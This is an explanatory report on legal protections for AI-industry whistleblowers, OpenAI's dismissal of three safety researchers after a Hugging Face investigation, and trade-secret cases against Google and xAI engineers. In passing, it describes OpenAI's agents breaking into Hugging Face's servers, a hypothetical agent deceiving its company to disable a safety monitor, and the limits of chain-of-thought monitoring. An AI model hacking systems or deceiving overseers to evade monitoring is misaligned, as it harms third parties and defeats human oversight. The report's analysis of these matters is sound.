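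Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law of 2016, a person who gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from claims under federal and state trade-secret law. An employer that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements can lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if it later sues the employee under the Act. The immunity doesn't stop a company from firing an employee for the disclosure, so the employee needs another law to protect their job.

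Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Most safety failures aren't securities violations, but lying to investors about one might be fraud. The SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

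The European Union's general 2019 whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, whom California's laws leave out, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects some people who go public, for instance because an authority failed to act on their report in time or because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Member states put the directive into effect through their own laws, so it is more useful to an engineer in a company's Dublin or Paris office than to one in San Francisco.

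### The unfinished federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. According to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the sponsors pointed to AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements, which they believed discouraged staff from approaching the government. The bill would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The same standard has protected federal civil servants for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

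Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could win back her job and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. That matters to other employees too, because they can learn what the law protects from a public judgment but usually not from a private arbitration.

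The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee and stayed there. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. But a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed by 50 to 46 in July, and the Senate still hadn't begun debate by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The dispute was over military action involving Iran and the defence bill's total cost. In late September Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. That bill was still pending on 5 November, Legal 500 reported.

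If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. The bill has sponsors in both parties, so the change of control won't necessarily hurt its chances.

Congress could also weaken existing protections. A package of AI bills in the House of Representatives would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The package came from a draft that had its own whistleblower protections. If Congress passed the package without equivalent protections, California employees could lose some of their rights under SB 53.

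### Company policies and the case for secrecy

A developer can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI has updated its policy on whistleblower complaints, after Anthropic took similar steps, and The Information judged that OpenAI had gone further. Such a policy can allow more people to report, or allow reports to recipients the law leaves out. But the company can change the policy, and an employee who relies on it may have to persuade a court that it was binding.

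SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, send each person who uses it a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer accused in it. LawAI adds that the law doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. Investigators could use a tool like OpenAI's special ChatGPT on such a report as easily as on a news article, though nobody has reported that OpenAI does so.

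OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports insiders, asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

The developers' case for confidentiality has some merit. An employee who wants to prove that a safeguard is weak may have to explain how to bypass it, and an agency that stores the explanation insecurely could expose it to attackers. Employees can also misjudge what they have seen, because another team may already have fixed the fault. The company may be unable to answer a public accusation without revealing more. Colleagues will also write less frankly about a failed test if they expect the press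 to publish their messages. When OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

Critics reply that a company left to decide what outsiders learn will hide whatever embarrasses it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points to an incident involving OpenAI's agents that the company kept quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had not disclosed such incidents as fast as it would have liked. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the two pieces are not independent. Still, the delay is a better argument than a general suspicion of companies, because OpenAI already had information that outsiders needed.

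The trade-secret argument is much stronger against publication than against a confidential report to a regulator. California exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows, so a rival can't get them by asking the state. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish annual summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A careful summary can show the public what kinds of problems employees are reporting without describing anyone's classifier. Hackers could still steal the reports from the state, but they could also steal the incident reports that developers must file.

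### One failed monitor, four recipients

The engineer whose company's safety monitor stopped working for a week can now choose more carefully whom to tell. Suppose she works in California for a large frontier developer, and the monitor was meant to stop the company's AI agents from attacking other computers.

If she tells the state attorney general, her best protection comes from the company's published framework. If the framework commits the company to monitoring its agents at all times, and she reasonably believes the company knowingly let them run without a monitor, she is reporting a likely violation of SB 53, and the law protects her whatever her job is. Without that commitment, she probably has to be a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe that the failure created a catastrophic risk. The failure might meet that test if the agents had the skill and access to attack a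 power grid, but it would not if they only sorted expense claims.

Her position also depends on why the monitor stopped. The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days if an agent deceived the company to disable the monitor, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this materially increased a catastrophic risk. She could lawfully tell the attorney general if she had good reason to think the company had missed the deadline. An ordinary software fault that harmed nobody would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

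She should be careful about what she attaches. The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers confidential evidence of a suspected violation, but it less clearly covers the monitor's source code if she reports a danger that broke no law. She could first describe the failure and its dates, then get advice before handing over the code. A contractor who made the same report would have no protection from retaliation under SB 53 or California's general whistleblower law unless a court decided he was really an employee. The proposed federal act would cover him.

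Going to a journalist is much riskier. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect disclosure to the public, even when the danger is imminent, and neither the trade-secret immunity nor the SEC rule covers disclosure to the press. The company could dismiss the engineer and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, even if the public benefited from what she revealed. An engineer in the company's Paris office might have a defence if she had first reported a breach of the AI Act to an authority and it had done nothing. The engineer in California would be safer criticising the company's published framework in an interview without mentioning the failure, provided she hadn't promised not to disparage the company, as in OpenAI's old exit papers.

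None of these laws protects her if she gives a new employer the old company's confidential information. She may take her general skill at building monitors to another job, but her duty to keep that information confidential normally continues after she leaves.

Telling an outside evaluator is the hardest case to judge. An evaluator from a private organisation is neither a government agency nor the employee's superior, so a report to one falls outside the protected channels in SB 53. If her job includes answering the evaluator's questions, the company has authorised at least some disclosure, and she may have broken no rule. It is less clear whether she has if the evaluator asks about agents in general and she mentions the failed monitor, which nobody told her to discuss or to withhold. The company could say that she exceeded her permission, and she could reply that she was doing her job. SB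 53 also wouldn't protect the evaluator if he took her account to the attorney general and the company retaliated by ending his access.

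## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers disagree about this kind of permission. The company says Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang broke clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, which included talking to outsiders, and that OpenAI was still writing some of the rules. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so most of the public record consists of claims from one side or the other.

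### From the Hugging Face attack to the dismissals

All three worked on keeping AI systems under human control. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out, called its chain of thought. A person or another program can read this text for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. The method stops working if developers build models that do most of their reasoning without writing it down.

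At OpenAI, Korbak studied why the reasoning of models like Astra, the company's newest, had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested models for behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for pacing. The three researchers gave this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter they wrote after their dismissal.

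In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR carry out a limited investigation and made Korbak its main technical contact. According to The Wall Street Journal, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR might get too little access. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help it read the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

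Greenblatt had also drafted a proposal asking AI companies not to build models that reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending it.

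On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak, and its security team questioned several employees and examined the three researchers' phones. Some of the three had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

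The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. In its initial statement, OpenAI accused three unnamed people of violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted by the blogger thezvi. The company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

The three published their letter on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to make sure people could still monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They agreed that the industry must preserve monitoring and said contracts with assessors were nearly ready. But they stood by the dismissals because their investigation had found "a significant breach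 of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter".

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and gave him until 13 November to answer (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). California has since sued OpenAI over the attack itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The lawsuit may reveal more about the investigation that Korbak and Balesni worked on.

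### Two accounts of the same conduct

The letter and OpenAI's statements show what each side claims, but neither includes the messages, policies or logs that could settle the dispute.

| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's public account | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | It was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals | Which messages broke which rule |
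| Balesni's work with other companies | He had permission to discuss it and removed sensitive details | A general charge of mishandling information | Whether anything he shared was still secret |
| The executive's mailbox | OpenAI gave Wang access and failed to remove it when she asked | It had no problem with the access itself | What, if anything, it objected to in her use of it |
| The article about Astra | None of them was the source | It investigated the leak | Whether it found the source |
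| A board-level memo | They heard rumours that someone had shared one, but OpenAI never asked them about it | Its statement of 9 October doesn't mention it | Whether the memo played any part |
| The further breach of trust | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled | It was significant and went beyond the letter | What it was, and who committed it |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that it wouldn't say what he had done wrong or when, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He told The Wall Street Journal that the company had objected to "unsanctioned channels". Both may refer to his Signal messages with Greenblatt, who was working for METR. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026),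 OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation when Fortune asked about them, but cited a pattern of misconduct involving several violations.

Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they protect a conversation if someone later steals or searches the phone. But they also destroy the evidence that an investigator would need. If Korbak and Greenblatt had written only on OpenAI's Slack, the company could have checked every message. Once Signal had deleted the messages, neither OpenAI nor Korbak could use them to show whether there had been a leak.

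In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. "Too much" could refer to how often he talked to them or to what he told them. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if he had revealed a design than if he had only talked to outsiders often.

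OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling Greenblatt about its model designs, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker behind the article about Astra. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being a source for The Information. Proof that an employee told Greenblatt something secret wouldn't show how it reached a reporter. The researchers also say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits, which is a reason to doubt that they wanted it published but doesn't show who the source was.

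Some outsiders regard the stated reasons as a pretext. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, calls them weak and points out that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers at the same hour but gave each a different reason. However, a single leak investigation that searches several people's phones and accounts may well find a different violation by each of them. A thorough enough search might also find some violation by almost anyone, so it matters whether OpenAI found and excused similar conduct among the other employees it questioned, which it hasn't disclosed.

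OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. It may also have legal reasons not to comment. Privacy is a weaker reason for withholding details from the three researchers themselves, although investigators sometimes do this to protect a source or a method of detection. Thezvi suggests OpenAI may have become more cautious after its explanation to Aschenbrenner made the company look worse.

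### Permission to talk to outsiders

Most employees can follow a simple rule against discussing unpublished work with anyone outside the company, but an employee whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions can't. She needs to know what she may share, with whom and through which channel, and who can approve anything the rule doesn't cover.

OpenAI says that its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues reply that the company was still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself, because nothing like it had happened before. Both statements could be true. A general policy could clearly forbid giving secrets to outsiders but leave engineers unsure whether a particular log must be kept from METR, which the company has invited to read logs. Neither OpenAI's statement of 9 October nor the letter quotes any policy, so an outsider would need to see the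 wording in force on the day of each disputed message to judge who is right.

Naming the recipient may not be enough either, because one person can have several roles. In August 2026 Greenblatt was an investigator on contract to METR and the chief scientist of another organisation, and he had written a proposal about what AI companies should build. An employee allowed to show him logs for the investigation wouldn't automatically have been allowed to discuss future models with him, even in the same chat.

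Balesni says that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. This is reasonable practice, but the author of a document is not always the best judge of what it gives away. For example, a proposal that companies avoid a certain design may suggest to a careful reader that one of them is considering it, even if the proposal names no company. Permission to discuss a subject is also not approval of a particular text. If a second person had reviewed the final version and OpenAI had kept a copy, the two sides could at least agree on what OpenAI had authorised.

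A written permission for the METR investigation could have been short. It might have let three named employees discuss the agents' logs with four named investigators, only on Slack, until METR published its report. It would have excluded model architecture and named a manager to decide doubtful cases. If METR then asked why part of an agent's reasoning was missing from the logs, the employee would pass the question to the manager, because the answer might involve the architecture.

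Such a rule protects both sides but takes time. If METR had 40 difficult questions, each depending on the previous answer, and the manager took one working day over each, approvals alone would take eight weeks. METR published its report less than two months after the attack. To work at that pace, OpenAI would have needed someone who could answer within hours, or to let its staff decide minor cases and record what they shared. Employees who can't get a quick answer must either hold up the investigation or share information without approval and risk their jobs.

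The rule would also need to include penalties for breaking it. Using the wrong app to discuss something METR was already allowed to know might deserve a warning, while revealing an unreleased design might justify dismissal. OpenAI's phrase "mishandled sensitive information" could describe either violation.

### A mailbox that stayed open

Wang's case instead concerns her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her to help with recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access nearly a year before her dismissal, when she no longer needed it, but that the department never did. She couldn't remove it herself, and the mail app on her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access. She says she told nobody else what was in the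 email.

According to Wang, OpenAI told her that it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening the executive's email. That is hard to reconcile with a single mistake, but the two sides may be counting different things. Mail apps often fetch new messages automatically, so a log might show many connections to the mailbox even if she had read only one message. OpenAI may also have evidence that she read more. The server's records might distinguish automatic fetching from reading. The IT department's files should show whether she asked for her access to be removed, and the executive would know whether she reported the mistake.

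A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. This makes the company's position less clear, because in its first statement it had accused the group of breaking rules on both accessing and handling information. It may have objected to something Wang did with an email, or dismissed her mainly for another reason. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, so if it accepts her account of the email, it presumably had some further reason to dismiss her.

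Access that outlasts its purpose is a common weakness and fairly easy to prevent. An assistant, a recruiter or a contractor gets access for one task, the task ends, and nobody has a reason to revisit the permission. The company could give each permission an end date. If Wang's had lasted 30 days, renewable only by the executive, it would probably have ended months before she opened the email. The mail system could also show delegated mailboxes in a separate window so that nobody opens a message in one by accident.

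End dates can cut people off in the middle of their work, and an executive who gets dozens of renewal requests may approve them all without reading them. But without end dates, a company relies on employees to ask IT to remove their access and on IT to do it. By Wang's account, she did ask but her access remained, which left her able to read confidential mail she had no use for and left OpenAI with a log that could make an honest employee appear to be spying.

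### Whether staff will keep talking

The three say their dismissals are frightening their former colleagues. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that people at OpenAI had become afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. In her post on X, Wang warned former colleagues that they "could be next, without being told why". These reports come from people in a dispute with the company, and colleagues who are afraid are unlikely to confirm them publicly. Thezvi noted that nobody still at OpenAI had commented on the dismissals. Staff might be afraid to comment, but the company may have told them not to, or they may know something that outsiders don't.

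OpenAI replies that its researchers argue about safety every day, that many of them already work with outside safety groups, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The three researchers' history gives this some support, since open criticism evidently didn't lead to immediate dismissal. Before his dismissal, Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he disliked much of what OpenAI did and was glad he could say so. Hundreds of employees had also taken a public position by signing the pacing petition. But a company can tolerate criticism for months and then lose patience. Balesni believes that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

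Even if OpenAI's account of its motives is accurate, the dismissals could deter legitimate work. An employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question doesn't know exactly why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. She knows that one of them was the company's contact with METR, that he says his conversations with METR were the stated reason, and that the company mentions a worse offence but won't describe it. She may reasonably decide to say less. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed someone for sending out the design of an unreleased model, she could avoid doing that and continue the rest of her work as before.

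OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without revealing private details by telling staff which rule the three researchers broke and what employees should do instead. It could also check whether employees are raising fewer concerns than before October, and whether more of them are declining to meet outside assessors. Either change would support the researchers' warning. Steady numbers would support the company, though some employees might keep attending meetings but speak less frankly in them. An anonymous survey might reveal fear that doesn't show up in either measure.

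Some deterrence is desirable, but warning about a fault can involve the same people and documents as leaking a design, so frightened employees may do neither. The lawmakers' letter to Altman describes the kind of warning that could be lost. Citing The New York Times, it says that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, the lawmakers added that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

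On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that the three researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give assessors employee-like access. Balesni said that in his last week at the company he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. The agreements let the assessors talk to some of the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Assessors can search the records they receive, but they may depend on one of those engineers to tell them that an important record is missing.

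## Engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and xAI

An employer can dismiss a suspected leaker itself, but it needs a court to get files back, win damages or see someone punished. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI instead brought civil suits against its former engineer Xuechen Li and, separately, against OpenAI, which had recruited some of its staff. Building a case against an engineer proved much easier than building one against the alleged beneficiary.

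### A year of uploads

Ding joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described the hardware and software for training large AI models: the chips Google designs for itself, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

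In February 2025, the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* put the number of files taken at more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors cited more than 500 files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and over 2,000 pages containing trade secrets.

Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. "We just need to replicate and upgrade it," one Zhisuan document said of Google's system. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company.

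In November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors on a stage in Beijing, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026). Google heard about the pitch at the end of December, Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports. Google's security staff then reviewed camera footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days that month, which made it look as though he was at his American office when he was in China. Google told the FBI within days, The Wire China reports, and on 6 January 2024 agents broke down his front door and searched his home.

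Google already had most of the usual controls. The US Department of Justice's first indictment, from March 2024, lists guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor login, data-loss-prevention software that logged certain transfers, and records of employees' uploads to file-sharing services. But Ding's job gave him privileged access, and uploading 1,000 files over about eleven months comes to only some 20 a week, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary work. Logging a transfer doesn't stop it, and somebody needs a reason to look at the log. The badge trick was also visible on camera, but nobody had a reason to watch the footage. A fingerprint reader, like those at OpenAI, would probably have prevented that trick, but not the uploads.

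### Seven convictions out of fourteen

Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported. The defence also argued that the documents weren't trade secrets and that many Google employees and contractors could open them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). After deliberating for three hours, the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

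On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but kept the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had shown the jury that Ding applied for a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, hoping to help China reach "the international level" in computing power, but he had finished copying the files by then. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind while copying them, and he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

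Twelve days later, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and described the same conduct as a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The maximum was ten years on each count, but the sentencing guidelines suggested six months at most, and the defence had asked for three months at home. Chhabria thought a sentence without prison would not reflect the seriousness of the offence or deter others. He also ordered more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

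The sentence is light compared with that of Anthony Levandowski, who took files about self-driving cars from Google before joining Uber. He pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 18 months in prison and ordered to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. A presidential pardon spared him the prison term.

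MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions did not require the standard of proof that the espionage charges had failed to meet. They probably affect Zhisuan little in practice, because Ding's lawyers had already told the court that it was defunct.

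### What a company has to prove

A company that sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the company took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it.

AI developers seldom struggle to prove secrecy in a trade secret claim. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, considers that model weights and private training methods easily qualify as trade secrets. A technique that any specialist could find in published papers would not qualify.

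The measures only have to be reasonable, so a successful theft doesn't show that they were inadequate. Prosecutors also had to prove that Google's measures were reasonable in the case against Ding, which is why the indictment describes badge readers at length. The defence disputed this by pointing to how many people could open the files, but the jury rejected the argument.

Misappropriation can mean acquiring a secret by improper means, disclosing it or using it, so an engineer who copies files to a private account may have broken the law even without opening them. The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that the secret was improperly obtained or came with a duty of confidence.

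In a civil trial the company only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true, whereas prosecutors must prove theirs beyond reasonable doubt. But prosecutors can obtain a search warrant before they charge anyone. A company must usually file a complaint with enough facts to make its claim plausible, and can demand the other side's documents only if the complaint survives. This difference in access matters most when any evidence would be at a competitor.

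### xAI's case against Li

In its *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, xAI accused Li, one of its first engineers, of misappropriating trade secrets, breaching his confidentiality agreement and the certificate he signed on leaving, unlawfully accessing computer data, and committing fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI claimed that he resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares, and that he took secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to bring to OpenAI.

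Much of xAI's case against Li rests on what happened after it confronted him. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, xAI says in its complaint that Li admitted in a handwritten document that he had taken confidential information, during meetings at a law firm's offices on 14 and 15 August with his criminal defence lawyer present. xAI also says that he deleted logs to hide his actions, changed important passwords after receiving its demand letter, and then claimed not to remember the new ones. Li denies wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed by US judge*. A signed admission would be powerful evidence, but so far the public has mainly xAI's description of it.

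The suit quickly led to a court order barring Li from sharing xAI's technology with OpenAI. At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order and objected only that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, since he also faced a criminal investigation (Bloomberg Law, *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe*, 2025). A parallel criminal investigation can slow a civil case because the defendant has reason to refuse to answer questions. Both the suit and the FBI investigation were still open in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*, and no judgment against Li has been reported since.

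### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had run a campaign to poach its engineers and obtain Grok's source code and other secrets through them. Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), OpenAI's law firm, replied that the complaint didn't allege that OpenAI had received or used any secret. OpenAI added that Li had never worked there.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 and gave xAI three weeks to rewrite it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in NDTV's *US Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Lawsuit Against Rival OpenAI For Now*. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, and Lin refused, saying xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit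 Against OpenAI* (2026).

The new complaint relied on Li's recruitment, during which OpenAI asked about his past work and he gave a presentation. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June. She held that asking a recruit to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI also hadn't shown that Li disclosed any secret in the presentation. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* notes that she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't file it again.

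Lin ruled on xAI's allegations before either side had to produce evidence, so she did not decide whether Li took anything. It seems better to require some evidence of the new employer's conduct before allowing a search of its files. If hiring an engineer were enough, any large developer could search the files of every rival that recruited from it, and its own staff would find it harder to change jobs. Some real thefts will go unpunished under this requirement, and xAI can fairly complain that a company rarely knows what happened inside a competitor until it sees the competitor's files.

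Even with the files, xAI would have struggled to show that OpenAI used what it had supposedly received. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the hardest questions in such cases. Copied code may contain the same odd variable names or bugs as the original, but a copied training method leaves much less to compare because a finished model consists of billions of numbers. The rival may also have had the same idea independently.

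### When the new hire knows the secret

An engineer may know a setting that stops large training runs from failing, which her employer found only after months of expensive experiments. If she moves to a competitor, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court restrict her new job only on evidence that she threatens to misappropriate trade secrets, not merely because of what she knows. Her legal position and her new employer's depend on what happens after she moves.

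| What happens at the new company | The engineer | The new employer |
|---|---|---|
| She uses her general skill at training models | Lawful | Lawful |
| She keeps old files at home and mentions them to nobody | Probably misappropriation | Probably not liable, because it received nothing |
| She gives her team the setting and explains where it came from | Misappropriation | Probably liable if the team uses it |
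| She passes the setting off as her own idea | Misappropriation | Unclear, because courts sometimes hold employers liable for what staff do at work |
| Colleagues find the setting through their own experiments | Lawful if she didn't guide them | Lawful, but harder to prove with her in the building |

A careful employer asks recruits to confirm in writing that they have brought no documents from their old employer, and tells interviewers not to ask for confidential details. It may also keep a new engineer off the project most like her old one for a few months. It should record the dates of its own experiments so that it can later show where an idea came from. These steps protect the old employer's secrets as well as protecting the new employer from a lawsuit.

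### The last weeks in the job

When someone resigns, security staff at the company they are leaving may set alerts for large downloads and review the person's recent activity. A 90-day review would have missed all of Ding's original uploads, because he finished them about eight months before he resigned. In December 2023 he downloaded the files from his own cloud account to his own computer, a transfer that might not have touched Google's office network. A two-year review would have covered the uploads, but somebody would have had to sort through two years of legitimate work to find them. Egress control doesn't depend on knowing who is about to leave, so it may protect better against someone who plans ahead.

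The company also takes back laptops, phones and badges and closes accounts, but this doesn't remove copies held elsewhere. If those copies are in a personal account, the company may need the former employee's cooperation or a court order to remove them, as xAI found when Li said he couldn't remember his passwords.

At an exit interview, the company asks departing employees whether they still have company material at home. Honest people often do, perhaps photographs of a whiteboard or notes in a personal app, and the interview gives them a chance to delete it, but a dishonest person will say no. Companies may also ask departing employees to sign a certificate like the one xAI says Li broke, typically declaring that they have returned everything. If the declaration is false, the company can bring another legal claim and has evidence that the person lied.

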